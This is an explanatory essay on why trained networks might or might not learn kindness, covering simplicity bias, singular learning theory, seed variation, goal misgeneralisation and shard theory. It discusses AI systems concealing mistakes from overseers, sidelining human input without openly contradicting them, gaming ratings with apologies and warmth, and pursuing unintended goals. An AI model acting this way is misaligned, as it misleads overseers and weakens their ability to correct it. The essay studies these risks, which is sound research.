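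When the correct function was simple, the network with the weaker bias towards simple functions made many more mistakes on the test. Yet even this network, with random weights, produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function.

The weaker bias was not enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. In the normal network, the probability of each one falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the total probability is about the same at every level of complexity, and the training data can determine which level the network ends up at. In the network with the weaker bias, the probability of each function falls more slowly than the number of functions grows, so the complex functions that happen to fit the data are together more probable than the simple ones that do.

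A counting argument leaves out how strongly training favours good solutions, which has to be compared with how far bad solutions outnumber them. If bad solutions outnumber good ones by a factor of 10³⁰ and training favours each good one by a factor of 10²⁵, training would still be 100,000 times as likely to find a bad solution as a good one.

A preference for simplicity helps only when the correct function is simple, and both networks did badly when it was very complex. The two networks compared similarly on handwritten digits and small photographs as on simple functions, which fits the common view that such data have a fairly simple structure. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than normal, and they warned that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find. They also think simplicity is only one of many biases in neural networks, and that much of the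 recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from other biases.

### Trading accuracy for simplicity

In these experiments, the researchers compared only functions that fit the training data perfectly. A language model never predicts its training text perfectly, so a simpler solution may be available at a slightly higher loss. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes when a Bayesian learner favours the simpler solution despite its higher loss.

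The learner begins with a prior over all settings of the weights and shifts probability towards those that fit the data. How much probability a region of similar settings receives depends on a quantity called its free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

The region with the lower free energy gets more probability. In the first term, n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region. The product nL is the total penalty for poor fit, and it doubles when the number of examples doubles.

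The second term penalises complexity. In it, λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Suppose a single weight w is best at 0. If the loss rises as w², w must stay within 0.01 of zero to keep the extra loss below 1/10,000. If the loss rises as w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, a range ten times as wide. The first case has λ = 1/2 and the second λ = 1/4. With n examples, the smallest detectable extra loss is roughly 1/n, and the share of settings within that tolerance shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ). Taking the negative natural logarithm of n^(−λ) gives λ log n. A small λ means that many nearby settings fit the data almost equally well, so the solution is simple in roughly the same sense as a short program that leaves most of its bits free.

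The common description of such solutions as lying in broad, flat basins of the loss is only approximate, because rescaling some of a network's weights can make a flat basin steep without changing the function the network computes. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to singular learning theory, also warns that generalisation does not depend only on broad basins.

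Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 50, while solution B is less accurate but simpler, with a loss of 0.012 and λ = 20. Their free energies change as the data grow:

| Training examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 304 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,430 | B |
| 180,000 | 2,405 | 2,402 | B, narrowly |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,276 | A |

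A's loss is 0.002 lower per example than B's, but its complexity term is 30 log n larger. The two differences balance when n / log n = 30 / 0.002 = 15,000, at about 180,000 examples. After that, A's better fit outweighs its complexity, because n grows much faster than log n. The switch is abrupt because the odds between two solutions are e raised to the difference in free energy. B is favoured by about 20 to 1 at 180,000 examples, while A is favoured by more than four million to 1 at 190,000. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, which could shift the exact switching point.

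Most of these results concern Bayesian learners, and SGD need not end up at the settings to which a Bayesian learner assigns the highest probability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that a network late in training resembles a Bayesian learner with more data, so that SGD reaches simple solutions first and more accurate ones later. They cite some evidence for this from a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues, who trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to infer a linear relationship from examples in the input and use it to make a prediction. The networks first approached a solution that inferred the relationship in a general way, then moved on to one that depended on memorising the training data. The general solution had the lower estimated λ.

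Small language models also seem to learn simple patterns first. According to studies that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues review, these models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer word sequences, and only later how to match nested brackets. This fits the theory, but it could also happen simply because common patterns produce larger gradients.

### When the intended solution is the complex one

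Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take A to be the behaviour developers intended and B to be a simpler, misaligned substitute. They argue that human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions. A rough rule that matches those values on most training inputs may therefore have a much smaller λ. Even if developers specified what they want perfectly, so that only the intended behaviour had the lowest possible loss, training on too little data could still produce something else.

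This could happen with the paperwork assistant. Suppose A reports every mistake that affects the user, while B reports only mistakes that appear in the documents the user has asked about. The two differ only in a few unusual cases, which cause the 0.002 gap in loss. If such cases were ten times rarer, the gap would be 0.0002, and the switch to A would come at about 2.2 million examples instead of 180,000. If they never came up in training, B would be favoured however much data there was.

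Developers may also push a model towards B after training. To run a network on a phone or a robot, they often remove some of its weights or store them less precisely, accepting a small loss of accuracy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this to make the problem worse, since it again trades accuracy for lower complexity.

They also worry about patterns that are common in the training data but that we would not want a model to act on. For example, a model might learn that human decisions are often worse than its own and start to sideline people's input without ever openly contradicting them. This could happen even if the ratings never rewarded it directly, as long as the pattern was so useful for prediction that training built it deeply into the network.

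These arguments show that good behaviour could be the more complex solution, but the theory does not require it to be. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the simpler solution was the one that generalised. If a network could represent a kind person's behaviour more easily than all the quirks of its overseers, the complexity term would favour kindness. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite, but do not estimate λ for any aligned or misaligned model.

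Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the standard theory's assumption that training examples are independent draws from a fixed source. A model in reinforcement learning helps create its own training data, because its actions determine which situations it meets next. An assistant that never considers confessing a mistake gets no rating for confessing one, however many examples it trains on.

They use the history of steam engines to defend their call for better theory against the objection that trial and error has worked so far. Engineers built steam engines by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and governments began to investigate. Making engines safe at those pressures required a better understanding of heat. The comparison makes it plausible that AI will need theory too, but it doesn't show when, or whether singular learning theory is the right kind.

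### Networks can ignore what they could have learned

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can completely ignore a more complex solution.

The researchers built data in which any one of several features was enough to identify the correct class. The simplest feature needed only one cut-off, with values above zero in one class and values below zero in the other. For the complex features, the two classes alternated in bands along the scale, so a network needed several cut-offs. The researchers could then measure a feature's simplicity precisely, by counting the straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the classes.

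To find out which features a trained network used, researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples so that it no longer carried any information. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features, in one case 249 of them, made no difference. Yet when the researchers removed the simple feature before training, similar networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, which showed that the networks could learn the complex features but didn't need to when the simple one was available.

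Shah and colleagues got the same result with images. Each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph below it, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four widely used types of image network relied entirely on the digit. One of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, but it did not use the photographs when trained on the combined images.

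In the most surprising experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while every complex feature was always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples, though any of the complex features would have given them 100%. Most of the networks got over 99% of their training examples right, so they must have fitted many of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new data. A simple rule with a long list of exceptions is not obviously simpler than a single complex feature. The networks' behaviour may therefore depend more on which feature they learn first than on a preference for the simplest complete solution.

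Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network relies on a feature that works in training but isn't what the task is about, as the game-playing agent did when it went right instead of toward the coin. Shah and colleagues found that two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered examples, did not make networks use the complex features in their data. But they had designed these data to contain an easy shortcut, so the results show only how extreme the bias can be.

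Simplicity bias can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can perform worse on one group than another, even when the data contain equal numbers of both, just because one group's examples are more complex for the network. An assistant might similarly learn to treat people well in common situations but do worse for people whose circumstances are harder to model.

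*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that when a problem has resisted solution for decades, a very simple solution to it probably depends on something superficial. The paper's method tests the data with a deliberately limited network. If even that network does well, the data probably contain a shortcut. Developers could try this on the ratings of the paperwork assistant. If a tiny network could predict high ratings from apologies and a warm tone, an assistant could earn them by apologising and sounding warm. Finding no such shortcut would be less informative, because a predictor of the overseers' approval could be far too complex for a tiny network to learn.

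### From small functions to niceness

These measures are hard to apply to niceness. Lempel-Ziv complexity works on a list of 128 outputs, but we cannot list everything an assistant might write in every situation. To count the pieces of a boundary, someone must first specify the competing features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, which is why earlier studies used partly artificial data. They supply a definition and prove that simplicity bias exists, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

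Fine-tuning also starts from a base model, whereas P(f) describes networks with random weights. The relevant comparison is therefore between the weight change needed to produce kind behaviour and the change needed for something else that earns the same ratings.

None of the studies described here measured how simple "being nice" is inside a large model. The local learning coefficient may be the most promising way to measure this, because researchers can estimate it for a trained network without listing the network's functions or features. To learn which mechanism training favours, they would need to compare estimates for two assistants with the same training score but different mechanisms, and they would need an independent way to establish which mechanism each assistant has.

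## Do repeated training runs find the same mechanism?

Nobody has yet compared the complexity of two assistants' internal mechanisms, but researchers can train a network many times and compare the results. One reader of the dialogue between Soares and Fernandez proposed this as a test of how many ways there are to do well in training. The reader would infer that there are many if the models generalise very differently, and few if they generalise alike. The second inference doesn't quite follow, because training could pick the same solution every time from many.

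When researchers repeat a training run, they usually change only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Differences between the runs then come from chance. Features that many runs share probably come from something the researchers held fixed, such as the data or the architecture.

Two models could have similar concepts, behave similarly in new situations, or have similar goals. Evidence of one similarity is not necessarily evidence of another.

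### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same data. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. On new examples from the same source as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of these examples.

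McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, whose examples expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that uses it will wrongly answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this one, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

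Chance therefore had a large effect on how far a model relied on the shortcut. But it made almost no difference when the first sentence was passive. No run got more than 4% of those examples right. In one example, the model had to recognise that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". Something common to all the runs must have caused that failure, whether the fine-tuning data, the architecture or BERT's pretraining.

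McCoy and colleagues think the loss has many low points that attract training equally, so small chance differences determine which one a network reaches. Juneja and colleagues later found support for this in the same 100 models, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). The models that did fairly well on the word-overlap examples lie in one basin of the loss, and those that failed lie in another. The first group used the structure of the sentence, while the second treated it more like an unordered collection of words. So the same data, architecture and pretrained weights led to at least two different mechanisms.

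### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut improves the score. For example, surgeons sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a network that relies on the ink will score better on photographs from their clinics. Every training run should learn that shortcut. When a process is underspecified, the shortcut scores no better than the intended solution, so different runs can learn different things.

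D'Amour and colleagues looked for such disagreements in several applications. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary photographs, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training. Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions varied in accuracy on some skin types, although the researchers regard that result as exploratory because some groups were small.

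Small tests can exaggerate the effect of the seed, because a model may do well on those particular questions by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to estimate how much of the variation in scores reflected real differences in quality. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of its underlying quality was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. A spread from 0% to 66% is much too wide to be explained by the choice of test questions.

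In an experiment closer to the question of how a model treats people, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether the models rated sentences about occupations, such as "a doctor is walking", as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between a model's ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds. A model's accuracy on the main task was only weakly related to how much it relied on gender, so keeping the most accurate model would have given developers little control over its stereotypes.

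The pretraining seed mattered too. In a related task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to show similar levels of stereotyping. If this holds for assistants, fine-tuning one base model 20 times would miss the variation that comes from pretraining, because every copy would start from the same pretrained weights.

### Do larger language models vary less?

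BERT is tiny by current standards, and its variability might disappear in larger models. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs in *PolyPythias*, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most runs trained very similarly, with a few outliers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-word probabilities across models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and then all but the smaller ones slowly converged again, with larger models converging faster. The models agreed more on common words and on grammatical words like "the" than on rare words and words that carry more of the meaning. Models could therefore agree closely on average but disagree in unusual situations, which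 are the ones that distinguish a niceness predictor from an approval predictor.

Chance can also determine whether a model has an ability at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes tasks that some models of a given size solve reliably while others, trained with different random seeds, fail completely. Larger models are more likely to succeed. In the paper's own experiments, an ability appeared suddenly when the model learned a relevant attention pattern, that is, which earlier words to draw on.

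*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that in smaller models, learning one ability leaves less capacity for others, and that the random seed influences which abilities the model learns. A large enough model might have the capacity for all of them.

Results for models with billions of weights are mixed:

| Study | Models | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models* (2025) | 1.3 billion weights, eight seeds | Accuracy varied greatly on most tests, even with the order of the data fixed |
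| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) | 3 billion weights, three seeds | Average score between 54.0% and 54.5%, but a spread of 1.6 points on a grammar test |

The second study attributes the stability it found partly to calculating each training step from a large batch of text, which reduces noise. The study used only three seeds, so it could easily have missed an outlier.

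These are mostly tests of ability, and there is less evidence about how assistants behave. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with two different seeds can give the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers rarely compare several seeds when they fine-tune large models, because of the cost. So the evidence that models converge on similar behaviour is fairly good for ordinary text and common tasks, but much weaker for situations unlike those in training.

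### Similar concepts

There is more evidence that models learn similar concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the hypothesis predicts this even for models that have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images.

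A representation is the list of numbers a network produces internally for an input, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. One way to compare two models is to take an item, find its ten nearest neighbours in each model, and count how many appear in both sets. If there are 1,000 other items and the models are unrelated, the two sets will share 0.1 neighbours on average. Sharing five or six would be strong evidence that the models organise the items in similar ways.

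Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once are harder to interpret. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the chance scores from shuffled items, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The similarity in which items are neighbours remained, but the distances between those neighbours differed across models.

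Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the overall convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best match. Shi and colleagues found that correcting this best-match score can make a trend disappear, and they consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

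Models that differ only in their seeds can also develop similar internal structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped four small language models and found that their large-scale organisation was very similar, although one developmental step occurred in only two of them.

Shared neighbourhoods make it more plausible that capable models will generally have similar concepts of honesty, disappointment and kindness, though these studies did not specifically test those concepts. But two models with the same concepts could use them differently, one to predict human niceness and the other to predict approval.

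### Similar goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal. In the best-known demonstration, an agent trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels of CoinRun, a game with enemies and obstacles, where only the coin earned reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran right to reach the end of the level.

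Unlike the copies of BERT, the agents did this consistently across several seeds. The data allowed either goal, and chance did not determine the choice, so the architecture and training method must have favoured going right. Agreement between runs therefore does not prove that the shared solution is the intended one.

Someone looking only at the agent's score could easily have missed the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but only because the coin was often in its path. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

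A result from Langosco and colleagues shows why similar concepts do not guarantee similar goals. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Both use the output of the same image-processing network. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. The actor reached it 114 times and went through every time. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, even though they shared a representation and were trained together.

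Changing the data had a large effect. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the remedy mentioned earlier, made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and moving it more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But a similar change was less effective in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then let it appear in an increasingly large region around it. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

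It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more to it than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in its maze agents, although both teams used the same broad type of image network.

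Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some had one target throughout, and others switched to a second target halfway. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairings. For each agent, they scored every object based on some of the agent's choices and used the scores to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, the predictions correctly identified the object that the agent chose more often. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences in situations that training had never covered.

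Those preferences depended on the whole course of training. Agents still valued features of their first target after moving on to the second, and if the two targets shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so they did not measure the effect of the seed. But they could predict an agent's preferences quite accurately from its training history, using a model with only a few adjustable parameters. That would have been difficult if the preferences were mostly due to chance.

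These experiments suggest that small agents with the same training can end up with similar goals. But "goal" here means a pattern of behaviour, and the agent that went right may have had only a habit of moving right. None of the studies of large language models described above compared goals between seeds.

### Rare situations that reveal the goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unintended goal can survive training if the situations that distinguish it from the intended one are rare enough. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the two goals lead to different behaviour in 1% of levels. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02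 of the best, the wrong goal can remain. The proof shows only that this is possible, not which goal the network's inductive bias will favour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose deliberately searching for situations that reveal which goal an agent has learned. A second system keeps choosing the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, the second system chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to the cheese. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In their experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

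The method works only if developers can create the revealing situations and reward the right behaviour in them. The paperwork assistant's overseers would reward the wrong behaviour in the missed-refund case, so training on more cases like it would teach the assistant to conceal its mistakes.

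## Is human niceness easy to learn for a network that already predicts people?

Unlike the maze agents, which started training with no knowledge of cheese, a base model already knows a lot about people when fine-tuning starts. To predict how a customer will answer a letter refusing him a refund, it helps to represent that he wants his money back and has already waited three weeks. Pretraining covers many exchanges like this one, so a capable base model presumably represents what people want, what hurts them and what they regard as kind. The main argument for expecting niceness is that fine-tuning can reuse these representations instead of building kindness from nothing.

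### Selecting a concept instead of building it

A 3,000-character explanation of kindness, written for a reader who had no idea of it, would take 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character, and 3,000 characters is short for such an explanation. But suppose a base model has about a million features, meaning internal quantities that each track something in the text, and one of them tracks what a kind person would do. If all the features are equally accessible, picking out that one takes only about 20 bits. A learner that prefers short descriptions could realistically learn kindness if it took 20 bits to specify, but not if it took 24,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has counted a model's accessible features or measured the description length of niceness.

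The network must also connect the selected feature to its choices. A base model already has part of this connection, because it writes the words it predicts for a character. If a text describes a kind bookkeeper who has just found a mistake, the base model continues with what such a bookkeeper would probably say. Fine-tuning might therefore produce a niceness predictor just by making the model treat the assistant in every conversation as a kind person. This shortcut is less reliable once training rewards results instead of imitation, because any computation that raises the reward can then grow stronger, whether or not it resembles a human character.

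### The preference fulfilment hypothesis

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, argues that human kindness reuses machinery that people need for other purposes. He starts with two people carrying a table across a room. They usually know without talking who should take which end, because each takes the end that minimizes their total walking. If one is a despot and the other his servant, the despot takes the nearer end and the servant walks further. In both cases, each person predicts what the other wants and will do. Sotala thinks people simulate each other like this in nearly every social situation. Even in a grocery shop, a customer knows how the others would react if he took off his clothes and danced.

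Kindness then needs only one more component, which makes a person value what the simulated people would prefer. Sotala has a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. He has no particular interest in them, but he is happy when his mental simulation of her predicts that she will enjoy a new one. If she had lost interest in dolls, he would want to know, so that he could respond to what she wants now.

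If this is right, work on making AI more capable could also make it easier to align. A system has to predict what people mean and want to follow their instructions well, so improving instruction-following would also develop most of the mechanisms needed for kindness. Sotala adds that infants show some desire to satisfy others, and that animals learn faster once they realise they are being trained and try to work out what the trainer intends. He takes both as signs that the ability is simple and natural.

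The argument leaves open the possibility of predicting people without being kind to them. Sotala notes that the despot's servant may hate the despot and still simulate his wishes to avoid punishment. Psychopaths may be a real example. Simon Skade, in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, favours a theory in which the human brain produces reward directly when a person imagines other people being happy, or approving of what the person did. Skade suggests that the reward from imagined approval is extremely weak in psychopaths, who mostly don't seem to value social norms for their own sake.

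One commenter on Sotala's essay called the extra component "the rub", and asked how it would work and whether it would still work in unfamiliar situations. The commenter said an AI would have to distinguish its simulations of people's preferences from its other thoughts, and would need a sensible way to handle someone who is drunk or whose wishes are the result of brainwashing. The commenter added that the same argument could apply to any concept, such as "not killing everyone". Sotala answered that simulating other people's preferences probably has a shorter and more natural description than such a specific concept, and that small changes to the reward might be enough to make an AI value the result, though he did not know which changes.

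Another commenter doubted that kindness is simple. An adult brain might contain hundreds of terabytes of learned information, and if even 0.01% of it concerned kindness, that would be about 10 gigabytes, or 80 billion bits. This estimate is a guess, but even if it is accurate, it would not refute the reuse argument. If predicting human text requires this information, the network has already learned it in pretraining, and fine-tuning only has to add the 20 bits that select it, plus the connection to choice.

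Sotala also asks whose preferences the AI would fulfil. It might be easy to attach an AI to one person or a small group and leave it indifferent to everyone else. Such an AI would be kind in his sense but still dangerous if the people it served were malevolent.

### Would a network have the same concept of kindness?

Reuse is possible only if the network has a suitable concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis, as Skade describes it, predicts that many kinds of mind, including humans and the AIs we are likely to build, will use roughly the same high-level concepts. For example, even an alien observer would probably group trees together. The studies in which different models placed the same items near each other fit this hypothesis, though they did not test kindness.

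A concept can be natural in a stronger or a weaker sense. Most civilisations would probably arrive at the concept of a sphere on their own. Hardly any would independently think of the exact shape of a human body, but aliens who dealt with humans would soon have a concept of it. Kindness might be natural only in this weaker sense, but a language model could still learn it because humans wrote its training text.

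One proponent of the hypothesis, replying to Soares, was agnostic about whether human values as a whole are a natural abstraction. He thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural abstractions, though he was not highly confident, and he accepted that the human versions might be specific to an environment of mostly human minds.

Skade expects concepts such as love and laughter to be harder to learn for a mind that lacks the corresponding brain circuits. "Kindness", "helpfulness" and "honor" may be relatively simple but less natural than they seem to us. A very capable AI might also come to think in finer concepts than ours, just as a physics student today thinks about voltage, which nobody could have explained to a person 500 years ago. Researchers still cannot interpret many of the features they find inside networks, perhaps because they haven't found the right methods,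 or perhaps because the networks divide up the world in unfamiliar ways. If the networks do, they could still have a concept of kindness because they have to predict people, but selecting that concept might take many more than 20 bits.

### How reward could attach to a concept

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, describes how a learner could come to value something it already has a concept of. A shard is an influence on decisions, built by past rewards and active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre CHAI, gives friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile triggers a reward in a person's brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, and these thoughts have more influence in similar situations.

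Pope and Turner's longest example is a baby whose brain produces reward when she tastes sugar. After she sips some apple juice, her brain strengthens whatever made her reach for the pouch. Once she has learned to keep track of the room, reward also strengthens turning round to find a pouch behind her. Later, when she can plan, the juice shard favours any plan that she predicts will lead to juice. She comes to value juice rather than the reward, because she was thinking about juice before each reward. A grown-up with such a shard would therefore not want a wire in her brain that set off the sugar reward directly, since she would expect to drink less juice.

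The same process could attach an assistant's behaviour to a concept from pretraining. Suppose the assistant admits a mistake partly because it predicts that the user would want to know. A high rating then strengthens that prediction's influence. A concept that the model already uses has an advantage over one that training would have to build. But the rating strengthens whatever caused the admission, which might have been a prediction of the overseer's reaction.

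Shard theory also explains why human kindness is uneven. Many people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but would not give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner think this is because most of the rewards that built people's concern for children came from face-to-face encounters. If networks learn in the same way, an assistant trained mainly on conversations might be kinder to the person it is talking to than to someone who appears only in its records.

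Small agents provide some evidence for contextual influences. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope described how Turner's group had examined an agent that learned to reach cheese in the corner of a maze. The agent went to the cheese when it was nearby and otherwise headed for the top right of its region. This looks more like two context-dependent influences than a single goal.

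Pope doesn't claim that the theory guarantees niceness. Some humans are evil, so a correct theory of how humans form values cannot rule evil out. He takes the human case to show that learning to predict the world, followed by some reinforcement learning, can produce real values. He also thinks that to reproduce something we don't fully understand, we should repeat the process that made it. For example, a painted copy of a painting will match the colours less exactly than a photograph, but it may reproduce the texture or smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to measure them.

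Critics of shard theory answer that people learn to cooperate because they live among others of roughly equal power, who punish them for behaving badly, and that a much more powerful system would not face the same pressure. A defender replies that the balance of power matters only through the rewards it produces, and that developers control an AI's rewards completely. This control doesn't help much when the overseers cannot tell good behaviour from bad.

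### Soares's case that niceness is unnatural

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues against hopes of this kind and names advocates of shard theory among the people who seem to hold them. He makes four claims, about the function of kindness, its details, the human brain, and what happens when a mind examines its own goals.

Kind people had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because kindness helped them form alliances. But Soares argues that instead of being kind, a mind could win trust by building a long record of honesty, making its thinking easy to inspect, or merging completely with its potential allies. Rewarding an AI for getting on with others could therefore produce any of these instead of kindness.

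A reviewer of most of the essays on shard theory agreed that trying to repeat the selection pressures of human evolution would be doomed. But the reviewer thought this was unnecessary, because engineers could reproduce the machinery behind human social instincts without repeating the evolution that produced it. Language models may acquire that machinery even more directly, since people who already had those instincts wrote their training text.

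Soares claims that a mind could adopt other people's goals in many different ways. Minds could vary in how far they adopt those goals, how long their patience lasts and what kinds of cheating they notice. Human minds settle these details in very specific ways, and a mind that settled them differently might not be recognisably nice. For example, people know that power corrupts and can guard against it. An AI might be corrupted by a slightly different kind of power that people wouldn't know to guard against.

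Sotala accepts that evolution gave humans complicated rules about when envy, fear or rivalry should suppress kindness, but he thinks the motive itself is simple and that an AI could have it without the rules. A niceness predictor would avoid part of the problem differently, because it would not need its own answers to Soares's questions. Human writing contains plenty of evidence about how long a kind person's patience lasts, but very little about how a kind person would behave with a million copies of himself, so the predictor would still have the problem in situations that no human has been in.

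Soares thinks humans probably model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves. If so, imagining someone else's pain can easily trigger pain. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or it might have several separate parts that serve the same function, so the same training might not give it empathy. He compares people who expect AIs to develop empathy to someone who knows only about animals and expects every powerful machine to taste good when cooked.

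Sotala replies that language models simulate people fairly well despite having a very different architecture. He adds that some autistic people, who had to work out explicitly what drives others, end up understanding them better than people who never needed to. These examples show that a predictor can model people accurately without sharing their internal mechanisms. Soares doubts that such a predictor would care about the people it models, and the examples don't show that it would.

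Soares's last claim is that when an AI reflects on conflicts between its tendencies, a small difference in how it resolves them could make a large difference to its final goals. Suppose an AI is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to people it cannot see, or it could discard the kindness altogether. Soares gives the example of a man who loves to mock a rival group but has a slight doubt about it. After enough reflection, he may side with the doubt, even though the pleasure was much stronger. An AI could likewise reject its kindness on reflection, even if the kindness was a strong tendency.

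The shard theory reviewer thought that an agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would avoid any resolution that it expected to remove that value. This is plausible, since someone who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him stop loving them. But this protects the value only once the agent approves of having it, and the reviewer agreed that getting an agent to that point is probably not trivial.

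### Expecting training to think as people do

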